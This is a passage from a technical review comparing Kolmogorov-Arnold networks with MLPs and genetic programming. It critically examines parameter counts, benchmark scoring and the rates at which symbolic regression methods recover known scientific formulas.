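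There are two reasons for caution about these figures. Yu and colleagues recorded the lowest test error each network reached at any time during training, which makes every network look better, though not necessarily by the same amount. They also trained on the formula tasks with Adam, a common version of gradient descent, whereas Liu and colleagues had used L-BFGS, which usually reaches much smaller errors on small, smooth problems. Yu and colleagues repeated some tests with L-BFGS and found much the same ranking, but those tests were on images and tables, not formulas.

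Ni and colleagues tested when it helps to put a separate curve on each edge of the network. They found a large advantage for KANs when each curve in the target depends on one input, and a much smaller one when a curve depends on several inputs together. Among small networks, MLPs often outperformed KANs on the second kind of target.

Which network needs fewer parameters depends on the formula. To represent sin(x₁) + … + sin(x₁₀), a KAN needs ten curves, or 60 spline coefficients on a three-interval grid. An MLP with a learned curve at each node needs ten nodes with ten weights and six coefficients each, about 160 parameters. For sin(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀), the same MLP needs only one node, with 16 parameters. The KAN needs eleven curves, or 66 coefficients, because it uses a whole curve for each of the ten linear terms, where the MLP uses a single weight. Scientific formulas contain both sums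 of functions and functions of weighted sums.

The comparison at equal FLOPs is probably unfair to KANs, because the standard program computes splines inefficiently. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) compared networks of shape [3, 16, 16, 2] and found that the KAN needs about six times as many multiplications as the MLP, far fewer than a hundred times as many. It suggests that smaller KANs could make up the difference. As evidence it cites the knot result, but it uses the comparison with DeepMind's large network, not the one with the 60-parameter MLP.

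FLOPs are also an imperfect guide to speed. *Kolmogorov--Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) describes KAN layers that ran several times slower than an MLP, even though their FLOPs were within about 1% of the MLP's, because their software was less efficient.

### Evidence from 2026

Newer studies use practical data instead of toy formulas. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of network to sort the rows of 12 public tabular datasets, such as medical records and satellite measurements, into categories. KANs were more accurate on nine of the 12, and their average accuracy across all 12 was 1.8 percentage points higher.

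This comparison used networks of the same shape. On nine of the datasets, both had two middle layers of 16 nodes, which gave the KAN about 16 times as many parameters as the MLP. On a dataset about employability, for example, the KAN had 7,012 parameters and was right 66.9% of the time, while the MLP had 433 and was right 62.1% of the time. The KAN's count is about 17.5 parameters per edge, more than any rule in the table above gives, perhaps because it includes numbers that the program stores but never adjusts, such as the grid points. Counting only spline coefficients would give 3,200, still about seven times the MLP's number.

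Toledo and colleagues also trained the MLPs, but not the KANs, with dropout, which randomly switches off nodes during training. Dropout can hurt a network with only 16 nodes per layer. On the three datasets where each row could have several labels, both kinds of network were larger, and the MLP did better on two of them.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Toledo and colleagues report an effect size of 0.46 and a p-value of 0.001, but with 12 datasets an effect of that size would give a p-value of about 0.14. The reported value is consistent with a test that treated each of the 60 training runs (five per dataset) as separate evidence. Runs on the same dataset are not independent, so the study can't show that KANs would win on a new dataset. It also gives no reason to think that KANs need fewer parameters, because it didn't test an MLP as large as the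 KAN.

*Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) studies the air pressure on the surface of a wing section. It uses 98 simulations at different speeds and angles: 39 for training, 20 for choosing settings and 39 for testing. The third network in the study is a graph neural network, which passes information between neighboring points on the wing.

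| Network | Parameters | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| KAN | 6,875 | 0.0346 |
| MLP | 725,249 | 0.0311 |
| Graph neural network | 299,285 | 0.0290 |

The KAN had about a hundredth of the MLP's parameters, and its RMSE was only 11% higher, though its average absolute error was 61% higher. This resembles the pattern of 2024, but Jaraiz and colleagues also trained smaller MLPs, which the earlier comparisons had not done. At a similar number of parameters, the MLPs came close to the KAN but were typically a bit worse. The large MLP was therefore much larger than it needed to be, and the KAN's advantage at equal size is small.

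Even that small advantage may partly be due to tuning. Jaraiz and colleagues searched thousands of settings for the KAN, but they made the small MLPs by shrinking a large one, apparently without retuning the other settings. The KAN needed the search, because training converged with only 312 of the 2,472 randomly chosen settings. The KAN also used polynomials instead of splines for its curves, so the result doesn't apply directly to the KANs that people usually turn into formulas.

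In a third study, *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, Čadež, Lee and Kim (2026) measured how the error falls as the number of training examples grows, rather than the number of parameters. They trained three fast variants of KANs to estimate physical properties of a magnetic material from simulated images. The mean squared error fell with exponents between 1.28 and 2.59, compared with 0.82 to 2.29 for MLPs in earlier work. With an exponent of 2, ten times as much data cuts the error a hundredfold.

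So the KANs generally gained more from extra data, although the ranges overlap a lot. The KANs' images were also cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, partly to limit the number of curves, so the results may not be directly comparable with those of the earlier MLPs. On ordinary image classification the KANs' exponents were lower, 0.4 to 1.5 at first, falling to 0.06 to 0.6 as the datasets grew.

The fourth-power law of the 2024 theorem is about grid size, so these figures can't confirm or refute it. The study does offer some evidence on parameters. The KANs for the magnetic data had between 31,481 and 5,225,280 parameters, and most of the gain from enlarging the network had been reached with 16 nodes in the middle layer. In one of the three variants, the learned curves within a layer nearly all had the same shape and differed only in scale. An MLP also scales a single fixed curve, using one weight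 per connection, so this KAN used little of its freedom to choose shapes.

### Few parameters and short formulas

For someone who wants a short formula, a KAN with fewer parameters is not necessarily better, because the number of parameters depends on the grid and the formula's length does not. Refining a [2, 1, 1] KAN from 3 intervals to 1,000 raises its parameters from 24 to 3,015, as Qiu and colleagues count them. After symbolification, both networks give three named functions with four constants each.

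The running example shows how the numbers shrink on the way to a formula.

| Stage | Parameters or constants |
|---|---|
| Trained [2, 5, 1] KAN, three intervals | 120 (Qiu and colleagues) or 141 (Yu and colleagues) |
| Pruned [2, 1, 1] KAN | 24 or 29 |
| The same network after symbolification | 12 |
| exp(sin(θ × x) + y × y), found by genetic programming | 1 |

The 12 constants sit in the formula like this:

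c₃·exp( a₃·( c₁·sin(a₁x + b₁) + d₁ + c₂·(a₂y + b₂)² + d₂ ) + b₃ ) + d₃

Several of these constants are redundant. Raising d₁ or d₂, for instance, only multiplies the exponential, as c₃ does. Once the duplicates are combined, seven independent constants remain. On clean data they come out as three ones, three zeros and π, which is why the printed result looks so short. On noisy data they would be numbers like 0.98 and 0.03. Genetic programming, by contrast, starts with small trees and adds a constant only when an edit introduces one, so this tree has only θ to fit.

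A formula with only one constant can still fit the data by chance, because a genetic program also chooses the formula's structure from a vast number of candidates.

The gap widens on larger problems. The knot network has about 200 parameters, which is very few for a neural network, but it has 31 edges. Replacing every curve with a named function would give a formula with 31 functions and 124 constants, too many to take in at a glance. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes a method that pushes a KAN towards few edges and named functions during training. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, it cut the active edges from 448 to about 61. With one function and four constants per edge, the formula would still have about 244 constants. On a small dataset about the noise of wing sections, 26 of the 30 edges stayed active.

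A formula from genetic programming is usually much shorter than one from a KAN. A tree of 21 nodes built from + and × has 11 leaves, so it can have at most 11 constants, and fewer if it uses any variables. In practice most trees have only a few constants, as Mao and colleagues found. A short formula may well fit the concrete data less accurately than the 61-edge KAN, because real data need not follow any short law. A KAN's parameter count gives little idea of how long its formula will be. The number of edges left after pruning is a much better guide.

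## How often does genetic programming recover a known formula?

Published recovery rates for genetic programming range from 0% to over 70%. They depend on the program, the choice of test formulas, and the rule for deciding that two formulas are the same.

### When do two formulas count as the same?

Most benchmarks follow a rule from *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, the 2021 paper that introduced SRBench. A candidate counts as a recovery if it differs from the true formula only by an added constant or only by a constant factor. If the true formula is x², then x² + 3 and 5x² both count, but 5x² + 3 doesn't because it differs in both ways.

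SRBench applies the rule by simplifying the difference and the ratio with SymPy, a computer algebra program. No program can do this reliably for every pair of formulas, because the general problem is undecidable. SymPy also misses some easy cases. In Martinek's example, it failed to match a denominator containing v₄² − v₅² with the same denominator written as (v₄ − v₅)(v₄ + v₅). A missed match counts as a failure, so a recovery rate based on computer algebra is a lower bound.

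Kahlmeyer and colleagues use a numerical check instead. They evaluate both formulas at 1,000 random points, with every variable between −100 and 100, and test whether the difference or the ratio stays constant up to rounding error. This check can wrongly accept a formula that is nearly right, so they treat the recovery rate it gives as an upper bound. To compare the two checks, they rearranged each Feynman formula to make an equivalent version and replaced x with x + 1 to make a wrong one. Both checks gave the right answer every time, but the numerical check took 0.03 seconds on average and the symbolic check took 2.55 seconds.

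That test was fairly easy because x + 1 is a large change, so it provides little evidence about near misses. The wide range of points can also make the output too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. In the running example, exp(sin(πx) + y²), this happens when y is beyond about ±27, which is true of nearly three-quarters of the points.

A search on noisy data may return the right form with 3.13 in place of π, which a strict check will record as a failure. Each benchmark therefore needs a tolerance for constants, and the tolerances differ. Martinek rounds constants to five significant digits, while SRBench's code ignores terms with coefficients below 0.0001.

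### Partial credit

Recovery is all or nothing, so some benchmarks also measure how much of the formula a program got right. The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct subexpressions that appear in both the program's formula and the known one by the number that appear in at least one of them. The tree edit distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one formula's expression tree into the other's.

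The best child in the worked search above, exp(x + y × y), is a candidate for the running example. The true formula has eight distinct subexpressions: x, y, π, π × x, sin(π × x), y × y, the sum and the whole exponential. The candidate has five, and three of them, x, y and y × y, are also in the true formula. The two formulas have ten distinct subexpressions between them, so the Jaccard index is 3/10. The edit distance is 3, because inserting sin and × above the x and π beside it gives the true tree.

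An edit distance of 3 is a larger error in a short formula than in a long one, so benchmarks divide the distance by formula size. Kahlmeyer and colleagues divide by the total number of nodes in both trees, here 9 + 6 = 15. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2024) divides by the number of nodes in the true tree alone and caps the result at 1. Lower scores are better in both versions.

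| Candidate | Recovered? | Jaccard index | Edits | Edits ÷ both trees | Edits ÷ true tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × exp(sin(π × x) + y × y) | yes | 0.80 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| exp(sin(π × x) + y × y) + 0.02 × x | no | 0.73 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| exp(x + y × y) | no | 0.30 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| x + y | no | 0.22 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The candidate with the spurious 0.02 × x predicts almost perfectly between −1 and 1, while exp(x + y × y) predicts badly. But exp(x + y × y) needs fewer edits to match the known formula, and which of the two scores better depends on the divisor. Even x + y gets some credit for using the right variables.

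To check their edit score against human judgment, Matsubara and colleagues asked 23 people who had doctorates or were studying for them to rate from 1 to 5 how close a program's formula was to the true one, using 24 problems. The ratings had a correlation of −0.42 with the edit score, negative because fewer edits mean a closer formula, and essentially none (0.005) with R². This is decent evidence that the edit score tracks perceived similarity. It doesn't show that a formula with a good score is useful, because the volunteers rated only closeness.

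### SRBench in 2021

The 2021 edition of SRBench tested 14 methods, ten of which used genetic programming, on 130 known formulas. The Feynman dataset supplied 116 of these. The other 14 came from Steven Strogatz's textbook on nonlinear dynamics and describe how systems such as a glider or a population of predators and prey change over time. Each method ran ten times on each problem and could evaluate up to a million formulas or run for up to eight hours. La Cava and colleagues also repeated the tests with random noise added to the output, at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of its typical size (root mean square).

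Without noise, AI Feynman found the exact formula 53% of the time, while the best genetic program, GP-GOMEA, found it 27% of the time. AI Feynman first tries polynomials and short formulas. If those fail, it trains a neural network on the data and uses it to look for symmetries that would split the problem into smaller ones. This method suits physics formulas well, and the program's creators had also compiled the Feynman dataset. On the 122 datasets without a known formula, AI Feynman made less accurate predictions than every other method in the study.

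AI Feynman was also sensitive to noise. At the highest noise level, it recovered fewer formulas than DSR and three genetic programs: gplearn, which is close to Koza's original method, and AFP and AFP_FE, which are open-source versions of the algorithms behind Eureqa. On the Strogatz formulas, the top ten methods hardly differed at any noise level.

La Cava and colleagues plotted the rates for the other methods but did not print the numbers, so the next table uses the order in their charts. It ranks six of the 14 methods on the Feynman formulas, separately by how often they found the exact formula and by how often they reached an R² above 0.999 on test data.

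| Method | Rank by exact formulas | Rank by R² above 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman | 1 | 5 |
| AFP_FE | 2 | 6 |
| DSR | 3 | 12 |
| GP-GOMEA | 8 | 4 |
| Operon | 9 | 2 |
| MRGP | 12 | 1 |

MRGP, a genetic program that fits a linear model to all the subexpressions of a tree, made accurate predictions most often but was among the methods that least often recovered the known formula. DSR showed nearly the opposite pattern. GP-GOMEA presumably placed eighth because the ranking covers all four noise levels, since it came second without noise.

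### SRBench in 2025

In the 2025 edition, Aldeia and colleagues replaced the 130 synthetic problems with 12 small datasets about scientific laws and empirical relationships. Some hold historical measurements, such as Edwin Hubble's 1929 data on the distances and speeds of galaxies. Others are simulations of known laws with 1% to 20% noise. Aldeia and colleagues plotted the size and accuracy of each program's formulas alongside those of the accepted law, but did not report a recovery rate to compare with the 53% and 27%.

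Of the 25 methods, only ITEA retrieved a first-principles law, and the only one it found was Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to the logarithm of their period. ITEA is a genetic program that builds formulas as weighted sums of simple transformed products. On almost every other problem, the programs returned formulas that were either longer and more accurate than the accepted law or shorter and less accurate. Some of the extra accuracy probably came from fitting noise. For Hubble's data, the formula nearest the law was a straight line with an R² of 0.86, and a longer formula with a higher R² would mostly be fitting the scatter.

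These were difficult tests for reasons that have little to do with the programs. For Kepler's law, the closest formula was

1.98·tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

where a is a planet's distance from the Sun. Its R² rounds to 1.00, although the true law is a power, a^(3/2). Aldeia and colleagues held out a quarter of each dataset for testing, so with only six rows that R² depends on one or two planets. They also standardized every column, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. As with the rescaled x² earlier, this makes the law longer: a^(3/2) becomes (m + su)^(3/2), where u is the standardized distance.

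The black-box half of the benchmark, 12 datasets with no known formula, had no overall winner either. On the project's web page, *A Living Benchmark for Symbolic Regression*, SRBench's maintainers advise using the 2025 results instead of the 2021 tables as baselines in new papers.

### Realistic physics and a second scoring

Matsubara and colleagues argued that the original Feynman data were unrealistic because almost every quantity, including constants such as the speed of light, took random values between 1 and 5. As a result, the law of friction, F = μN, and the force on a charge, F = qE, were the same problem with different letters. About a quarter of the problems had at least one such duplicate. Formulas from relativity were also hard to distinguish from their everyday approximations over such narrow ranges.

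Their benchmark, SRSD, keeps 120 formulas but fixes the constants at their real values and gives the variables ranges that an experiment might produce. Most variables cover two orders of magnitude. The benchmark divides the formulas into 30 easy, 40 medium and 50 hard, according to the number of operations and the width of the variables' ranges. Combining the three groups gives these totals for six of the eight methods.

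| Method | R² above 0.999 | Formula recovered |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 47.5% | 26.7% |
| uDSR | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| DSR | 42.5% | 15.8% |
| AI Feynman | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| gplearn | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| E2E | 18.3% | 0% |

uDSR combines DSR with genetic programming and a pre-trained transformer. It was accurate on all 30 easy formulas but recovered only 15 of them. AI Feynman's recovery rate was far below its 53% in 2021. The computing budgets were different, but the more realistic data are a likely cause of much of the drop.

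Matsubara and colleagues also made a version of each dataset with one to three irrelevant columns, since experimenters often measure things that turn out not to matter. With these columns added, PySR's recovery rate fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. DSR remained accurate on 43% of the problems, but nearly half of its accurate formulas used an irrelevant column, and it recovered only 3% of the laws. So a high R² is weak evidence that a program has found even the right variables.

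Martinek reran the SRSD problems in 2025 with a different scoring method. A formula counts as recovered if it appears on his list of accepted answers. When a program finds a new acceptable form, he adds it to the list by hand. Accepted forms must be algebraically equivalent to the original and at most 20% longer. He tested PySR's engine and TiSR, another genetic program.

| SRSD formulas | PySR, Matsubara and colleagues | PySR's engine, Martinek | TiSR, Martinek |
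|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60.0% | 86.0% | 100.0% |
| Medium | 30.0% | 46.0% | 78.0% |
| Hard | 4.0% | 17.4% | 42.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 44.7% | 69.4% |

The same program's result rose by 18 points, but the scoring was not the only change. Matsubara and colleagues scored one formula per problem, the one with the smallest error on validation data. Martinek counted a success if any formula on the program's Pareto front matched his list. He also capped the length of formulas in each search at 1.5 times that of the true formula, a hint that a scientist looking for an unknown formula would not have. He acknowledges that this cap introduces some bias. He left out three problems because SymPy kept failing on them, and he used his own time limit and library of functions.

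Martinek ran new searches instead of applying both scoring rules to the same formulas, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from fairer scoring. But the rise is nearly three times the gap between PySR and uDSR in the original study, so recovery rates from different papers can't be compared, even when the papers test the same formulas.

The comparison between TiSR and PySR's engine is better evidence, because both ran on the same machine under nearly the same rules. The gap of 25 points is large, but Martinek and his colleagues wrote TiSR, and he allowed it only constant exponents, which made its search space smaller. The data were also free of noise, and a formula could count only if it matched the test data to within one part in a hundred million. The 69.4% is therefore weak evidence of how TiSR would do on measurements.

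### A thousand secret formulas

Developers can also tune their programs to a benchmark whose formulas are public. ERBench, by Kahlmeyer and colleagues, has 10,000 public formulas for development and 1,000 secret ones for testing, generated by a method that is also secret. Anyone can request data for the secret formulas, run a program on their own computer and submit the results. The website shuffles the problems, rows and input columns for each request and returns only average scores, so repeated requests reveal little about any one formula.

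Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran five programs with default settings, and ordinary linear regression as a baseline. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Program | Recovered | Jaccard index | Edits to the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29% | 0.49 | 13.4 |
| gplearn | 5% | 0.27 | 45.2 |
| DSR | 0% | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| E2E | 0% | 0.17 | 30.4 |
| Operon | 0% | 0.13 | 37.0 |
| Linear regression | 0% | 0.25 | 14.6 |

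PySR recovers far more formulas than the other programs. Linear regression does surprisingly well on the partial scores. Its formulas need fewer edits to match the true formula than those of any program except PySR, mainly because they are short, like x + y in the worked case. Long wrong formulas contain many subexpressions that the true formula lacks, which lowers the Jaccard index.

PySR's average of 0.49 includes the formulas it got right, so Kahlmeyer and colleagues are wrong to say that its incorrect formulas share half of their components with the truth on average. If the 29% that PySR recovered each score 1, the rest average about 0.28, barely above linear regression. The true figure may be a little higher, because a recovered formula with an extra constant scores below 1. PySR's incorrect formulas on this benchmark therefore usually share little with the true ones.

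### What makes a formula hard to recover

Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran PySR on the public Feynman formulas, varying one condition at a time to see where it fails. Formula length mattered most. PySR recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operators, but its recovery rate fell quickly after that and was close to zero above 13 operators, which is consistent with how the search space grows with length.

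Noise lowered the recovery rate steadily, and more data raised it. In a separate test on 40 Feynman formulas without noise, sample size had little effect. PySR recovered 96.5% of the formulas with five sample points per input variable and 100% with 80. The graph-based program UDFS recovered all 40 at every sample size. These rates are much higher than the 29% on the secret set, which suggests that the 40 formulas were among the easier ones.

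Recovery also depends on how the inputs are spread, and it can depend on their range. PySR's recovery rate was up to about 10% higher when the inputs were spread evenly over their range than when they came from a random mixture of clusters. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested two search programs on exp(x) − x³ and found that the recovery rate changed when they shifted the interval of x away from [−5, 5]. This happens because the cube is tiny relative to the exponential at large x. At x = 15, the exponential is about 3.3 million and the cube is 3,375, or 0.1% of it, so a formula without the cube leaves the search almost no error to correct.

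The secret formulas probably include many long ones, since the public synthetic formulas are spread roughly evenly between 4 and 15 operations. PySR struggles over most of that range. Random compositions of functions may also be unlike laws of nature, which are often short. The 29% is therefore a fair score for comparing programs on ERBench, but it isn't the probability that PySR would recover a new law.

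Recovery rates are much higher for short formulas. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Monte Carlo Tree Search for Symbolic Regression*, tested PySR and DSR on sets of short textbook-style formulas with at most two variables. Each program ran 100 times and could evaluate two million formulas per run. On a set of 12 formulas, PySR recovered 74% and DSR 84%. The rates for PySR and DSR respectively were 72% and 70% on a set of six, 65% and 100% on a set of five with constants to fit, and 46% and 30% on a set of 22. DSR, which scored zero on ERBench, did better than PySR on two of the four sets.

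### Why an accurate program can score zero

Operon was the most accurate method on the 2021 datasets without known formulas, but it recovered no formulas on ERBench. Both results can be right, because a formula can be accurate and still be quite different from the true one.

An R² above 0.999 allows a typical error of up to about 3% of the output's standard deviation. Many formulas fit that well over a limited range, but only a few are equivalent to the true one. Minimizing error does not favor those few unless the data are so clean that the true formula has a clearly smaller error than the rest. With noise, a longer formula, such as the one with the spurious 0.02x, can have the smallest error. The true formula may then be elsewhere on the Pareto front, so it matters that Martinek scored the whole front.

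A library chosen for prediction can make the problem worse by ruling out recovery before the search starts. In four of the six settings that La Cava and colleagues tried for Operon, the library had only addition, multiplication and a smooth substitute for division, a/√(1 + b²), which avoids dividing by zero. With a = 100x and b = 100y, this expression differs from x/y by at most 0.005% for any y above 1. It predicts very well in that range, but it is not x/y, and it has the wrong sign for negative y. La Cava and colleagues added any missing operators before they tested the known formulas, so this is unlikely to explain Operon's low rank in 2021.

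Operon's leaf weights also make recovery harder to detect. For x + y it fits c₁x + c₂y, and unless c₁ and c₂ are equal to within the tolerance, neither the difference from x + y nor the ratio to it is constant. A scientist would round the weights and see the law at once, but an automatic check may miss it.

### Are default settings fair?

It is reasonable to benchmark programs with their default settings, because many scientists never change them and a benchmark that tuned every program would have to decide how much effort to spend on each. Aldeia and colleagues also found that some methods did best with their defaults. But developers choose defaults for a purpose, which for a program like Operon is mostly accurate prediction.

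The settings also differ in ways that make the zeros hard to interpret. Kahlmeyer and colleagues list a budget of 50,000 formulas per problem for DSR, a fortieth of what Huang and colleagues allowed. DSR learns from the formulas it has already drawn, so a small budget could lower its score a lot. The budget probably contributed to its score of zero, although the longer formulas in ERBench would have lowered the score in any case.

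La Cava and colleagues did tune Operon in the 2021 study, and it still ranked ninth of 14 on exact formulas, which suggests that its weakness on recovery is real. This is only a partial check, because they tuned it for accurate prediction on the datasets without known formulas. Nobody in these studies tuned Operon for recovery, for example by limiting its formulas to a shorter length or by choosing from its front with a stronger preference for simplicity. ERBench's 10,000 public formulas would allow that kind of tuning before a run on the secret set.

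## How often do KANs recover a known formula, and how do they compare side by side?

Liu and colleagues call genetic programming brittle and argue that KANs suit scientific discovery better because their training is continuous. Gradient descent changes a KAN's curves gradually, so a user can inspect them partway through training and correct any that have gone wrong. A curve remains useful even if the function it represents, such as the Bessel function J₀, is missing from the library.

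This describes KAN training well. But to get a formula, the user must choose a named function for each curve, which is a discrete choice, like replacing a sine with a logarithm in an expression tree. Several recent methods change how or when this choice happens, but few of their tests measure how often they recover the known formula. The most informative recovery rate is 48% on the SRSD physics formulas, achieved by a program that combines KANs with other techniques.

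### Why naming the curves fails

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trace many failures to two causes. Over a limited range, several functions can fit the same curve almost equally well, so a small change in training can change which function is chosen. The standard program also chooses a function for each curve separately, without checking how the choice affects the rest of the network.

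Suppose the data from the running example, exp(sin(πx) + y²), cover only x between 0 and 1. The curve from x is then half a wave, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The table shows how well three candidate functions fit it. The last two columns show what each function gives outside the data, at x = 2.5 and y = 0, where the curve should be 1 and the output 2.72.

| Name for the curve | R² for x from 0 to 1 | Curve at x = 2.5 | Output at x = 2.5, y = 0 |
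|---|---|---|---|
| sin(πx) | 1 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 3·exp(−1.645(x − 0.5)²) − 2 | 0.9999 | −2.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.98 − 4.12(x − 0.5)² | 0.997 | −15.5 | 0.0000002 |

The second candidate, a bell curve, stays within 0.012 of the sine between 0 and 1. A spline trained on noisy measurements can easily be off by more than that, so the noise may determine which of the two scores better. A program that favors simple functions may even choose the parabola.

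A wrong name also affects the other curves. At x = 0 the parabola gives −0.05 instead of 0, and the exponential turns this into a 5% error in the output. If the program then retrains the network, the other curves shift to compensate and may no longer look like a square and an exponential. A wrong name is more likely when a network has more curves. A program that names each curve correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all three curves of a pruned network right 73% of the time and all 15 curves of the unpruned network right 21% of the time.

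A KAN can fail because of its shape, before its learned curves are matched to symbolic functions. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* reports tests on ten short formulas from the Nguyen benchmark, including 2 sin(x)cos(y). A KAN without a middle layer can only add a curve in x to a curve in y, so it cannot represent this product. Its R² was −0.04, slightly worse than always predicting the average. With three middle nodes, R² rose to 1.0000.

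Larger networks have a different problem because they can spread a simple function over curves that correspond to nothing in the library. The same tests counted a curve as nameable if a sum of at most two named functions matched it to within 1% of its spread. For the typical formula, all the active curves were nameable in a KAN without a middle layer, 17% with three middle nodes, and 7% with an added multiplication node, although the fit was nearly perfect in all three cases. For example, a KAN with a multiplication node fitted sin(x)/x accurately, but none of its curves was nameable.

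These results weaken the case for inspecting a KAN partway through, because the user can always look at the curves but often cannot identify the formula from them.

### Testing names inside the network

Sovrano and colleagues propose choosing the function that replaces each curve by its effect on the whole network. Their method takes the most important curve that has not yet been replaced and tries 25 candidate functions in its place. For each candidate, it trains the whole network for 100 steps, records the error on held-out data and restores the old network. It keeps the candidate with the lowest error and moves on to the next curve.

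On clean data this method would reject the parabola in the example, because adjusting the other curves cannot fully compensate for its error. On noisy data it could still choose the bell curve. It also takes 2,500 training steps to name one curve, whereas each ordinary stage of training in the study took 200.

A version that needs less computation puts all 25 functions on every edge, each with an adjustable weight, and trains these weights with the rest of the network. It gradually discards the functions with the smallest weights and tests only the five that remain inside the network. This version never finished a successful run on two of the ten test formulas. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that it discarded the right functions before the weights had settled.

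The ten formulas came from the original Feynman dataset. Sovrano and colleagues tested each method's sensitivity to its settings by varying the network's width from 5 to 100 nodes, the strength of the sparsity penalty and the number of pruning rounds, one at a time. Testing names inside the network gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas. On the other three, the standard method did best when applied to a KAN with smooth bumps instead of splines. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the advantage of testing names inside the network over the standard method was clearest on five formulas.

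The largest improvement was on the friction law, F = μN, where the median squared error fell by 99.8%, from 9.49 with the standard method to 0.021. Both inputs vary between 1 and 5 in this dataset, which gives the output a variance of about 26. The standard method's typical run therefore left more than a third of the variation unexplained, even though the formula is a single multiplication and the network had multiplication nodes. An error of 0.021 is still well short of an exact answer, since the true formula would have almost no error on clean data.

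The results also depended a lot on the random start. On the formula for kinetic energy in three dimensions, three runs of the standard method with identical settings had an average squared error of 1,310 and a standard deviation of 2,210. The new method averaged 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

This is good evidence that the standard way of naming curves is unreliable, at least with a short training schedule. It is weaker evidence about recovery, because the study scored formulas by their test error and inspected the formulas only informally. The new method also used far more computation than the standard one. Sovrano and colleagues didn't run genetic programming on the same problems.

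### Choosing names during training

*Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* describes S2KAN, which makes the named functions available during training. Each edge function is a sum of named functions, polynomials, waves and a spline, and an adjustable gate controls each term. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on open gates. The gate on the spline should close if a few named functions are enough, and otherwise the spline remains.

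On the concrete-strength data, 78% of S2KAN's active curves matched a named function to within 1%, compared with 0% for an ordinary KAN. S2KAN was slightly less accurate, with a test R² of 0.894 against 0.915. On the Nguyen formulas, S2KAN's share of matching curves was never lower than the ordinary KAN's in 180 comparisons across formulas, network shapes and tolerances. This comparison somewhat favors S2KAN, because the functions used to judge the curves overlap with those it trains on.

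But S2KAN was less accurate than the ordinary KAN on the Nguyen formulas. Its typical error was within 1% of the output's spread in 23 of 30 combinations of formula and network shape, compared with 29 for the ordinary KAN. It did worst on sin(x²)cos(x) − 1, where its R² fell to 0.95 and 0.80 on the two larger shapes, although the ordinary KAN fitted the formula almost perfectly. Presumably some of the closed gates had removed terms that the network needed.

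Even when every curve in a network is a known function, the formula for the whole network can be long and unfamiliar. The S2KAN study doesn't count how many of the ten formulas the method recovered, and it compares S2KAN only with ordinary KANs.

Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-KAN*, go further and use no splines. Each node forms several weighted sums of its inputs and applies a mixture of named functions to each sum. Training gradually narrows these options until the node keeps one sum and one function. A final round of training then adjusts the constants. Because the functions are at the nodes and act on weighted sums, the design is closer to an equation learner network than to an ordinary KAN.

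On 250 samples of x², Symbolic-KAN correctly kept x in its first layer and x² in its second. The harder tests are less convincing. In one, Faroughi and colleagues gave the network a chemical reaction-diffusion equation and 100 measurements. The true solution was sin³(6x), which can be written with two sines as ¾ sin(6x) − ¼ sin(18x). On the range from −4 to 4, the trained network used 24 functions in four layers, 21 of them sines or cosines.

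Faroughi and colleagues take the many sines and cosines as a sign that the network was uncovering the correct form. But sine and cosine were two of only five functions in the library, and a sine of a sum of cosines of sines is very different from the true formula. The network's error was 0.9%, against 21% for both a KAN built from polynomials and a standard neural network, so the study supports Symbolic-KAN as a way to solve equations numerically. It doesn't report a recovery rate or a comparison with genetic programming.

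### KAN-SR on the SRSD formulas

Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez (2025), in *KAN-SR*, do report recovery rates. Their program splits a problem into smaller ones and trains only small KANs, in these steps:

1. It fits a list of simple products and ratios, such as θ₁x₁x₂ + θ₂, and stops if one is accurate enough.
2. It trains KANs with a single layer, in which each unit either adds its curves or multiplies them.
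3. It trains an ordinary neural network on the data and uses it to look for simplifications, as AI Feynman does. For example, if adding the same amount to two inputs never changes the output, only their difference matters, and the program can replace the two inputs with one.
4. It transforms the output, for instance by taking its logarithm, and tries again. The running example then becomes sin(πx) + y², which a single layer can represent.

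The program picks a function for each curve by minimizing the candidate's squared error multiplied by 5^Θ, where Θ is a hand-set score for the candidate's complexity. It can also train deeper KANs, but Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez switched this off to show how much the simplifications achieve.

KAN-SR was tested on the 120 SRSD formulas, including the version with irrelevant input columns, and with up to 10% noise added to the output. The table gives recovery rates, with totals that combine the three groups.

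| SRSD formulas | KAN-SR | PySR | KAN-SR, irrelevant columns | PySR, irrelevant columns | KAN-SR, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 20.0% | 53.3% |
| Medium | 60.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Hard | 12.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| All | 48.3% | 26.7% | 44.2% | 6.7% | 23.3% |

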